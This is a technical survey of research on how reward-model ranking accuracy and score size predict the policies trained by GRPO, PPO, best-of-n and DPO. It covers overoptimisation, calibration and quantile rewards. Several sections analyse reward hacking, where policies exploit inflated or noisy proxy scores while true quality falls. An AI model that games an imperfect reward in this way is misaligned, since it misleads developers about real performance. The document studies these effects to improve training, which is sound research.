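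Razin and colleagues also trained three of the policies with GRPO, which divides by the spread of rewards and so largely removes the advantage of high variance. RM-Gemma-2B still produced the largest proxy gains, as expected if these gains partly reflect its more widely spread scores. The best reward model again differed between policies, but for the two Llama policies the differences between reward models were mostly within the variation between runs. Some of the dependence on the policy therefore probably comes from ranking, since a reward model can rank one policy's responses better than another's.

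### Why rescaling is not enough

Multiplying all scores by a constant raises the variance, but it did not change the results in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, and larger scores amplify the sampling noise along with the signal. Adam, the usual optimiser, also rescales every update, which removes much of the effect of the scaling. As *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* points out, Adam does not help a prompt with low variance, because other prompts in the batch still dominate the update.

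GRPO does enlarge the small gaps on such prompts, along with any noise in them. Suppose a reward model's scores have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise makes up about 1% of the variance of the scores on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 1, but 80% where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.05. GRPO gives the two prompts advantages of the same size. If it didn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, the second prompt's advantages would be about one-ninth as large as the first's.

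*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses this model of noise to explain its results. Removing GRPO's division improved the quality and diversity of responses with a Bradley-Terry style reward, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to a prompt's reward variance. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes the same problem in image generation. Two popular reward models, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give nearly identical scores to different images for the same prompt. GRPO then optimizes mostly for meaningless differences, and image quality falls while the score rises.

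Enlarging small gaps between rewards can help when the gaps reflect real differences between responses. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards speeds up convergence. On two sets of mathematics problems, the benefit was largest in the middle of training and on harder prompts. A developer cannot use reward variance to determine whether the gaps are real, because noise in the scores raises it just as real differences do.

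### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Correct rewards can slow training through low variance at the start, and also when a policy is much more likely to write a mediocre response than an excellent one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study the second case in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, using a single prompt with exact gradients and no KL penalty. If the responses have nothing in common, each logit grows at the rate given earlier, the response's probability times its advantage. The logit of a common response with a modest advantage can therefore grow faster than that of a rare response with a large advantage.

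In their example, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and three bad ones −1. In one version, the policy starts with a probability of 5% for the best response, 50% for the mediocre one and 15% for each bad one. The average reward is 0, so the best response's logit grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The policy comes to write the mediocre response almost every time, and the best response's probability falls to about 0.02% before it starts to recover. Training stalls because the best response is now so rare and, with the average reward close to 0.8, has an advantage of only 0.2.

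Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average proxy reward then starts at −0.9, so the best response has an advantage of 1.9 and every other response has a negative advantage. The policy moves directly to the best response. Integrating the growth rates shows that training on the correct rewards takes more than a thousand times as long to reach it. Shang and colleagues prove that the difference in time grows without limit as the best response's initial probability approaches zero.

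Initial reward variance would have predicted the opposite result, since it is 0.82 for the correct rewards and only 0.19 for the wrong ones. The correct rewards lose their variance during training, when nearly all the policy's responses become the same mediocre one.

Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on the true reward:

- **Harmful:** a bad response gets the highest score, which leads to reward hacking. A bad but common response with a middling score also does harm, because training can stall on it.
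- **Harmless:** a wrong score is below the policy's initial average, so the response generally gains no probability. Errors on responses that the policy hardly ever writes also have little effect.
- **Helpful:** a common, mediocre response gets a low score.

An error on a rare response can be harmless in a short training run but do damage in a long one. The harmlessness result covers a limited training time, so it is consistent with the earlier proofs, which describe the end of optimisation and show that one rare response with a high score could take over the KL-penalised optimum. Under the theorem's conditions, if the responses' feature vectors have length one, each extra unit of training time makes the permitted initial probability at least 22,000 times smaller.

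Whether a low score for a mediocre response helps also depends on how similar that response is to the best one. If the network represents the two in similar ways, making one more likely also makes the other more likely, and rewarding the mediocre response may be necessary for the network to learn the best one. If the two pull the network in opposite directions, the stall gets worse and can be permanent.

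Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. Each response had to satisfy two formatting rules, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point per rule, and the other gave a point only if the response satisfied both. When the policy initially satisfied one rule much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier rule. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both rules in roughly half the runs and neither in the others. When the two rules were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

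### An adjusted ranking accuracy

Shang and colleagues propose a version of ranking accuracy that ignores some mistakes that are probably harmless. An example counts as correct if every rejected response scores below the preferred one, as usual, or if every rejected response scores below the policy's average score on that prompt. They estimate the average from 10 sampled responses.

The adjusted measure depends on the policy and, unlike ordinary accuracy, on the size of the scores. This is a weakness because one inflated score among the 10 samples can raise the average above the scores of all the rejected responses, and ranking mistakes would then not show up in the measure.

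They tested it by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM as the true reward. The table, calculated from their published results, shows the rank correlation between each measure and the gain in true reward, and how much of the best possible gain a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

| Policy | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, adjusted | Gain lost, ordinary | Gain lost, adjusted |
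|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | just under 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

The adjustment clearly helped on the two Llama models and made little difference to the correlations on the others. No correlation reached 0.4, and with 13 reward models, correlations that arise by chance have a standard deviation of 0.29. Shang and colleagues found similar trends with another dataset, another true reward and a GPT model as judge. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. Accuracy predicted the results much less well when they measured it on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

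Neither ordinary nor adjusted accuracy predicted the failure of one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8%, the sixth highest of the 13 reward models, and it was the best of the 13 for training OLMo-2-1B-SFT. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, however, it lowered the true reward by 1.9, while the other twelve raised it by 0.35 to 0.46, and the GPT judge preferred the trained policy to the original in only 0.9% of comparisons. Its adjusted accuracy on that policy was 85.0%, higher than that of four reward models that improved the policy.

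### What squared error misses

Measures of level do not solve this problem, because they also penalize every deviation from the true reward. Shang and colleagues make this point about mean squared error. In the stalling example, the correct rewards have an R-squared of 1. The scores that put the mediocre response at −1 have a mean squared error of 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.62 over the initial policy's responses. The variance of the true rewards is 0.82, so the R-squared of these scores is about −1. This is a worse fit than giving every response the mean true reward, yet these scores train the policy over a thousand times faster than the correct rewards do.

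A perfectly calibrated reward is therefore not always the best one to train on, at least when training time is limited. Improving calibration can reduce reward variance, because a reward model with high uncertainty about a prompt's responses gets its lowest squared error by giving them similar scores. Similar scores leave the policy little to learn from, but they also limit the harm from noise, so the smaller spread is not necessarily a disadvantage.

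Squared error also does not depend on the direction of a mistake. Suppose the response with a 50% probability has a true reward of −1 and the reward model gives it 0.8. The mean squared error is again 1.62, but the policy now stalls on a bad response.

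## Experiments comparing ranking accuracy with the policies that result

The most direct test of ranking accuracy is to measure it for several reward models, optimise a policy against each, and see whether the more accurate models produce better policies. Several groups have done this since 2024 and found correlations between accuracy and policy quality ranging from above 0.9 to below zero. Much of the difference comes from which reward models and test pairs they chose.

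### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran an early study of this kind as a simulation. They trained ten reward models on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each model so that the worse response counted as the better one. Each model then served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 gold–proxy pairs.

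The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model that was also the starting point for the reward models. Wen's team optimised it against each reward model by best-of-n, with n = 1,280, and by PPO without a KL penalty. Their measure of the outcome was

share of possible gain = (gold score using the proxy − initial gold score) / (gold score using the gold model − initial gold score)

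If optimising against the gold model raises the gold score by 4 points and optimising against the proxy raises it by 3, the share is 0.75.

The Spearman correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench's prompts and responses was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different outcomes. Wen and colleagues also ranked the policies by outcome and divided one by the rank of the most accurate proxy's policy. The result averaged 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. If that policy always ranked second, the average would be 0.5.

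These figures are less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs, because the pairs come from only ten reward models and ten PPO policies. In another PPO experiment, described in an appendix, with the same reward models and again no penalty, the correlation was 0.48 instead of 0.61. That difference is about as large as the one between best-of-n and PPO.

Flipping labels at random also shrinks the gaps between scores. Suppose people prefer one response to another 95% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 2.94. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the preference rate in the data falls to 72.5%, and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.97. The less accurate reward models in this experiment therefore probably had smaller score gaps as well, so a correlation between accuracy and outcome could be due to either or both.

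### Measures of order and calibration compared

Wen and colleagues then collected five responses per prompt and compared several measures of reward model quality. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each of four measures and the outcome.

| Measure of the reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Information coefficient (rank correlation within each prompt) | 0.664 | 0.680 |
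| Pearson's correlation within each prompt | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

The information coefficient was not meaningfully better than accuracy. Pearson's correlation also accounts for the spacing between scores, but this added almost nothing, even for PPO. Calibration error barely predicted the outcome.

This is the most direct comparison of order and level in any of these studies, but calibration was unlikely to matter much in its setup. Best-of-n ignores the size of scores, and without a KL penalty, multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor does not change which policy is best. The team also trained with OpenRLHF, whose batch normalisation removes any scale error that all prompts share. Expected calibration error also ignores ranking, so it would be a poor predictor on its own even where calibration matters. A fairer test would measure whether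 calibration error improves predictions that already use accuracy. The team did not test pooled R-squared.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and the outcome by only 0.02 for best-of-n and 0.03 for PPO. When the total number of responses was fixed, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When the number of comparisons by simulated, error-prone annotators was fixed, extra responses per prompt helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but made no significant difference for PPO.

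The quality of the responses in the test pairs mattered more than which language model wrote them. Accuracy was most informative about the resulting policy on pairs of a top response and a middling one for PPO, and on pairs of a middling response and a poor one for best-of-n. Wen's team attribute this difference to PPO being the more aggressive optimiser, so that its policy ends up among responses with high gold scores. The PPO result agrees with the proofs that mistakes among the best responses are the most harmful. The best-of-n result is harder to explain, because best-of-n with n = 1,280 also depends almost entirely on the top of the ranking.

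### What accuracy should imply about overoptimisation

If a proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, accuracy determines how much of a proxy gain is real. Wen and colleagues derive the relation by considering two random responses. The proxy puts them in the wrong order when the difference in noise is larger than the difference in gold scores and has the opposite sign. How often that happens depends only on

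d = variance of the gold score / (variance of the gold score + variance of the noise)

The same number d is the average rise in the gold score for each extra point of proxy score. The team solved the relation between d and accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

The fraction of any gain in proxy score that is real, d, is 0.5 at a ranking accuracy of 75% and about 0.90 at an accuracy of 90%.

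The best-of-n results did not all follow this curve. The gold score hardly fell during optimisation when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels. But when 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped, the score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as some in the unflipped case. Independent normal noise cannot make the gold score fall, so these proxies must have had errors of another kind.

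The team conclude that accuracy alone can miss overoptimisation. But this evidence comes from best-of-n, which depends only on how a proxy ranks responses, so the size of the scores cannot explain it. Proxies of equal accuracy must have differed in which responses they misranked.

### RewardBench 2 and the same reward models under two optimisers

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict results with existing and newly trained reward models. For best-of-n, they used the open language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick one response per prompt. The Pearson correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the average result was 0.87.

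The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made little difference. The high correlation therefore applies to cases where responses to the same prompt vary a lot in quality.

They also trained the same language model with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tests. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint across a range of training settings. The starting policy scored 54.1. The best-of-n and PPO columns below use different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

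| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

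Malik's team do not report a correlation for PPO, but the one calculated from their published results is 0.72 over all 17 reward models and −0.72 without the three deliberately poor ones. The benchmark could identify a very poor reward model, but among the other 14, higher scores tended to go with worse PPO results. The PPO results of the nine models in the first row differ by only 1.2 points, so there was little difference to predict among them.

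The negative correlation comes mainly from the three reward models built on Llama. They had the highest benchmark scores and the strongest best-of-n results, but PPO training with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Malik's team attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, which started from differently trained versions of the same base model. They advise developers to train a reward model from their own language model, following the recipe of a good published one, instead of using the published model directly.

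A mismatch at the start of training cannot be the whole explanation, because the same reward models worked well for choosing among the same policy's responses in best-of-n. Either the reward models became less reliable as PPO changed the responses, or PPO was affected by something in the scores that does not affect best-of-n, such as their size. The team repeated these runs with a KL coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. Lowering the coefficient that much is like multiplying all scores by about 1.5, so this result rules out only a small error in the scale of the scores.

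Four other sets of accuracy scores, including those from the original RewardBench, showed the same pattern. The benchmarks' scores for the 17 reward models correlated with each other at 0.89 to 0.98, so using a different benchmark would not have helped.

### How the choice of test pairs changes the result

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of building an accuracy test. They used mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, so people's conflicting preferences do not affect the outcome. They applied each test to 14 open reward models and optimised two policies against those models, by best-of-n and by PPO.

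They also defined a degree of overoptimisation, γ. They fitted the best-of-n curve from Gao and colleagues to the true reward and to the proxy reward as n rose to 1,024. γ is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve, so a value of 0 means the proxy tracks the true reward perfectly. γ predicted the results of both best-of-n and PPO well, with a squared correlation (r²) above 0.7 for PPO. But measuring γ takes more than 500,000 reward model evaluations per reward model, so the team looked for an accuracy test that could replace it.

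The table shows how closely accuracy on four of the tests matched γ when γ was calculated with either correct answers or a strong reward model as the true reward.

| Correct responses | Wrong responses | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.01–0.03 |
| Three versions in different styles, from GPT-4o | Three versions in different styles, from GPT-4o | 0.32–0.41 |
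| One, a human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.60–0.82 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.84–0.94 |

Accuracy on the mathematics part of RewardBench, shown in the first row, was almost unrelated to overoptimisation. One reason is that the human-written solutions skip steps. They averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for the machine-written ones, so a reward model could distinguish the two by style or length without checking the mathematics.

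All 16 tests measure only how reward models rank responses, but one of them predicted the PPO results with an r² above 0.83, a correlation of at least 0.91. Accuracy can therefore predict the outcome of policy gradient training well if the test pairs are good enough, at least in mathematics. Because this test was chosen as the best of 16 on 14 reward models, its r² overstates how well it would do elsewhere, but chance cannot easily explain the gap between the best and worst rows.

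Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark only to match γ. One test had an r² of about 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with the PPO results. But with 14 reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be noise.

The match between test prompts and the policy's eventual use also matters. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine popular reward models and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies through Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The reward models' accuracy on earlier votes from the same website had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the policies' final ratings. Their accuracy in their weakest category of prompts had a slightly higher correlation, 0.80. Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

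With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. That correlation is also one of the best results among the many measures the team tried. The negative correlation for RewardBench may be partly due to how the team chose the reward models, since all nine already scored highly on it.

The size of the reward scores could not have affected this experiment, because training used only their order. Frick and colleagues trained with DPO, which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Each reward model scored 16 responses to a prompt. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the lower ranks. Reward models with equally high benchmark scores still led to different policies.

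### Do moderately accurate reward models train better policies?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy rather than the most accurate ones. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers, and saved versions at many points during training. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used PPO to train three small T5 language models, stopping each run if the policy moved too far from where it started. They give no correlation coefficient.

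The evidence for a paradox is weak. Other reward models scored the policies, and their accuracies on the three tasks were 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly higher than those of the best reward models being tested. The team also picked the best policy from a grid of reward models and training lengths. Even if the results were mostly noise, the best policy would usually fall somewhere in the middle of the grid, because most of the combinations are there.

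Chen and colleagues suggest that the best-performing reward models gave more suitable rewards, and they compared the average and spread of the rewards during training. The best-performing model's rewards varied more than the most accurate model's on relevance and completeness but less on factuality, so higher variance doesn't explain all three results. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of accuracy and score size, because longer training usually increases both.

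### Adding rewards to token probabilities

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied a method in which the size of a score has an immediate effect. A service that adapts to each user's taste cannot afford to train a separate policy for everyone. It can instead keep one policy and use a personal reward model while the policy writes. At each step, reward-guided decoding picks the next token, out of the policy's most likely candidates, with the highest value of

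log(probability under the policy) + λ × reward

where λ sets how much the reward counts. Multiplying all rewards by three has the same effect as tripling λ.

The team measured what they call policy accuracy, the share of response pairs for which this combined score ranks the user's preferred response higher. On a set of summaries, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the reward model's own accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.31 for the smallest of three policies, and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger ones. On a set of conversations, it was between 0.17 and 0.29. One method's reward model ranked 77% of the summary pairs correctly, but combining it with the smallest policy gave a policy accuracy of 50%, below the 62% that the policy achieved without any reward model. Another method's reward model ranked 83% correctly, and the combination had a policy accuracy of 81%.

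Only eight methods in the experiment on summaries have both figures. For unrelated rankings of eight items, tau has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the data are compatible with no relationship and also with a fairly strong one. A badly scaled reward could produce this pattern by outweighing the policy's probabilities or by being too small to change them. Another possible cause is that reward-guided decoding uses reward models to score unfinished text, while most of these models were trained on complete responses. The experiment does not separate these causes.

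Rezk and colleagues point out that policy accuracy is still measured on fixed responses, so they also compared generated paper titles with the titles that users, who were researchers, had given their own papers. Methods whose reward accuracies differed by 20 percentage points produced titles of almost the same quality. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, including some of the user's past preferences in the prompt worked better than using any of the reward models.

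### Is PPO harder to predict than best-of-n?

If PPO's sensitivity to the size of scores matters in practice, accuracy should predict best-of-n results better than it predicts PPO results. The main figures from Wen's team fit this, at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The table shows results from three of the studies that tested both methods. One is *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which measures how well reward models follow individual users' preferences and uses a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The figures for Malik's team are calculated from their published results.

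| Study and test | Correlation | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, original RewardBench responses | Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Wen and colleagues, responses from one of three other models | Spearman | 0.68–0.70 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Wen and colleagues, responses from the policy's own model | Spearman | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Wen and colleagues, five responses per prompt | Spearman | 0.66 | 0.67 |
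| Malik and colleagues, all 17 reward models | Pearson | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Malik and colleagues, without the three poorest | Pearson | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The gap appears in four rows and not in the other three. The first four rows use the same reward models and policies and differ only in the responses used to measure accuracy. The gap disappeared with responses from the policy's own model and with five responses per prompt. Neither change could have affected how PPO reacted to the size of the scores, so the gap in the first row comes at least partly from RewardBench's response pairs.

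Wen's team give a different explanation, describing best-of-n as a more local and stable method than PPO, which makes its results easier to predict. Best-of-n chooses among responses that the initial policy already produces, while PPO moves the policy towards responses that the accuracy test may not cover. PPO results also depend on chance during training, and this random variation lowers any correlation with accuracy.

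Their experiment with different KL penalties supports this explanation. The correlation between accuracy and PPO results was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. A penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which should make its results easier to predict. It also makes the best policy depend on the size of the scores, so if size were the main problem, adding a penalty should have made accuracy a worse predictor. The evidence is modest because each correlation again comes from ten reward models.

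Prompts also affect the two methods differently. Best-of-n treats every prompt separately, but PPO trains one network on all of them, so what the network learns from one kind of prompt can change its answers to another. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics and only 0.15 with PPO results. Rewording the test prompts without changing their meaning had little effect on the correlation for best-of-n, but the correlation for PPO weakened as the team reworded more prompts.

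### What a correlation cannot separate

A correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ in accuracy. *R-Align* (2026) examined generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, their accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, but all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%. In such a narrow range, small measurement errors can hide a real relationship. A score that also checks the reasoning correlated at 0.95. However, the comparison included the team's own reward models, which were designed to reason better, so the high figure partly reflects the difference between those models and the rest.

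Including very bad reward models in a study can raise the correlation between ranking accuracy and policy performance, as it did for RewardBench 2, from −0.72 to 0.72. The evidence for accuracy is weakest when a developer is choosing between several good reward models, which span a narrow range of quality. Shang and colleagues tested 13 reward models, measuring accuracy on the training prompts themselves, and also found no correlation above 0.4.

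None of these studies varied accuracy alone. Flipping labels, training for longer and starting from a different language model all change which responses a reward model misranks, how spread out its scores are and how large its biggest errors are. A strong correlation between accuracy and policy quality could therefore come partly from score size, and a weak one from ranking mistakes that average accuracy doesn't reveal. Measuring the effect of score size requires changing the scores without changing any ranking.

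## Experiments that change reward size and keep the ranking

"Calibration" refers to two operations, both of which can change the size of reward scores without changing their order. Level calibration adjusts the scores to match the quantity they stand for, such as a human rating or the probability that an answer is correct. Quantile calibration replaces each score with the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, which discards the original size.

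Suppose a policy has four equally likely responses to a question, and they are correct with probabilities of 0.10, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. Level calibration uses those probabilities as the scores. Quantile calibration gives scores of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, if a response counts as half a win against itself. The gap between the two best responses, only 0.01 under level calibration, is now as large as the gap between the response that is probably wrong and the next one, which is probably right. Both sets of scores have the same ranking accuracy, so if training on them produces different policies, the difference must come from the size of the scores.

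In one such test, Razin and colleagues divided a perfect reward model's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which made training much slower. They deliberately chose an extreme distortion. Developers need to know whether correcting the size of real reward models' scores leads to better policies.

### Correcting for how people use a rating scale

People who rate responses from 0 to 100 use the scale differently. Some give almost everything between 60 and 80, while others use the whole range. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this with a separate slope and offset for each rater:

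predicted rating = slope × reward score + offset

If a reward model scores two responses 1 and 2, a rater with a slope of 5 and an offset of 65 should rate them 70 and 75. A rater with a slope of 20 and an offset of 30 should rate them 50 and 70.

A slope fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so Raj moves each one towards the average slope. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

τ² / (τ² + V)

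where τ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose a rater's own slope is 16 and the average is 10. If V equals τ², the weight is 0.5 and the corrected slope is 13. For the raters with the fewest ratings in Raj's data, V is about four times τ², which gives a weight of 0.2 and a slope of 11.2. The offsets get the same treatment.

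Multiplying scores by a positive slope and adding a constant does not change their order. On PRISM, a public collection of ratings from people in 75 countries, pair accuracy was 0.6834 both with one correction for everybody and with individual corrections. The root mean squared error on held-out ratings was 25.52 points with the shared correction and 23.33 with individual ones, a drop of 8.58%. Without the shrinkage, the error with individual corrections would have been 23.73 points. The individual correction needed at least five ratings per person to beat the shared one, and it made predictions worse for 28% of the raters.

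Most of this gain has little to do with the reward model. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets appears even when the reward scores are shuffled, because knowing that someone rates generously helps predict their rating of any response. Offsets also cancel when the same person compares two responses and in the KL-penalised optimum, so a sizeable improvement in level error can leave training almost unaffected.

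Raj does report a training experiment, in a single sentence. The experiment used PPO to train a Qwen-2.5-7B policy against the Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B reward model. With the uncorrected scores, the reward collapsed at KL divergences of 1.0 and above. With the corrected scores it did not collapse, and a judge put the gap between the two at 2.16, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Raj describes the experiment as pre-registered but doesn't identify the judge or its scale, and gives no training curves, KL coefficients or number of runs. Raj also doesn't explain whose slope and offset apply to a new response from the policy that nobody has rated.

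The missing details could change what the result means. Using a single slope for every prompt would have had the same effect as changing β, but varying the slope between prompts would not. The experiment is well designed to isolate the size of the scores, but one sentence about it is too little to rely on.

In another experiment, Raj relabelled preference pairs with the corrected scores and trained new policies on them with DPO. For Mistral-7B, accuracy on pairs from unseen users rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points over seven runs. The gain probably comes from replacing people's inconsistent choices with the reward model's rankings. The correction is unlikely to be the direct cause, because when its slope is positive, it never changes which of two responses scores higher for a given rater.

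### Replacing scores with quantiles

Balashankar and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of responses' helpfulness, then used it to score 100 reference-policy responses to each of 10 random prompts. For most of the prompts, the scores were unevenly spread, so plotting them against their ranks did not give a straight line. The departure from a straight line varied between prompts.

The team call this miscalibration, but the sizes of the scores may still be accurate. If nine responses in ten are good and the tenth is terrible, accurate scores should be unevenly spaced. The measurement does show, on a small sample, that a one-point difference in reward can correspond to a large difference in rank on one prompt and a small difference on another.

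Before training, one method draws 100 responses to each training prompt from the reference policy and scores them. During training, a new response's reward is the share of those 100 that it outscores. With 95% probability, this estimate is within 0.14 of the true share for every possible response.

The team also prove that, with quantile rewards, the KL divergence measuring how far the optimal policy moves depends on β but not on the reward model or the prompt. For small β it is about log(1/β) − 1 nats, so the values they used, from 0.01 to 0.09, correspond to divergences from 3.6 down to 1.4 nats.

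Quantile rewards make a single inflated score much less dangerous. In the earlier example, a reward model gave the worst of 1,000 responses the top score, and at β = 0.1 a score of 2 was enough to give that response most of the probability under the optimal policy. With quantile rewards, it gets about 1% of the probability however high its score, and the average true reward stays at about 0.89. A weaker penalty gives less protection, and at β = 0.01 the worst response gets about 10% of the probability.

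To test the method, the team trained PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, with PPO on three tasks and used a larger reward model as the judge, which agreed with human labels on about 77% of pairs. On helpfulness and harmlessness, quantile rewards gave a higher win rate than raw scores at the same KL divergence, and on summaries they matched the best existing methods. The team described the overall advantage as slight. Because they compared policies at equal KL divergence, a scale error shared by all prompts can't easily explain the advantage.

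The effect was larger when the team chose reward sizes to suit how people would use the policy. If a user will see the best of four responses, only the top of the distribution matters, so the team trained on e^(10u), where u is the quantile. A step from the 90th percentile to the 100th then raises the reward 148 times as much as a step from the 40th to the 50th. For the case where an attacker samples four responses and keeps the least safe, the team used −e^(−10u), which puts the same emphasis on the bottom.

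| Task | Use of the policy | Best-performing reward | Gain in win rate over the best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best of 4 | e^(10u) | up to 3% |
| Summaries | Best of 4 | e^(10u) | up to 8% |
| Harmlessness | Worst of 4 | −e^(−10u) | up to 5% |

All these rewards rank the responses to a prompt identically, including the plain quantile u, which is optimal for drawing a single response. Yet the policies trained on them differed in quality. This is good evidence that reward size matters under PPO with a KL penalty, and it also means that no single set of reward sizes is right for every purpose.

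The team's evidence on reward hacking is less direct. They added a phrase to the preferred responses in the training data, such as "Sure" for helpfulness, and then tested the reward models on pairs where the worse response contained the phrase. Calibrated reward models were more accurate on these pairs. But the team proved that exact quantile calibration preserves the order of any two responses, so it cannot raise accuracy on such pairs. The difference must come from how they estimated or trained the calibrated version. They also did not train a policy in this test.

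They also compared their method with a version of GRPO that used the same number of reward evaluations. The two methods had similar win rates for single responses at a given KL divergence. Unlike quantile calibration, GRPO keeps the relative spacing of scores within a group, so the spacing apparently made little difference on this task.

### Bounded and rank-based rewards

A compromise is to keep the size of small gaps and limit large ones. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare each response with one or more reference responses and use

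reward = average of σ(score − reference score)

where σ is the logistic function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that people prefer the new response to a reference response. It changes fastest when the two are about equally good. A response that scores 5 points above the reference gets 0.993, and another 5 points would add less than 0.007, so the policy gains almost nothing from pushing an already high score higher.

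Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) observe in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any monotone transformation of a reward still moves the policy towards responses that people prefer. They look for the one that makes training equivalent to sampling from the reference policy conditional on the response being good. With β = 1, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies each response's probability by e^reward, so the reward has to be the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. If that probability is σ(score − reference score), the reward is log σ(score − reference score). This reward cannot exceed zero but has no lower limit, so a very bad response still receives a large penalty.

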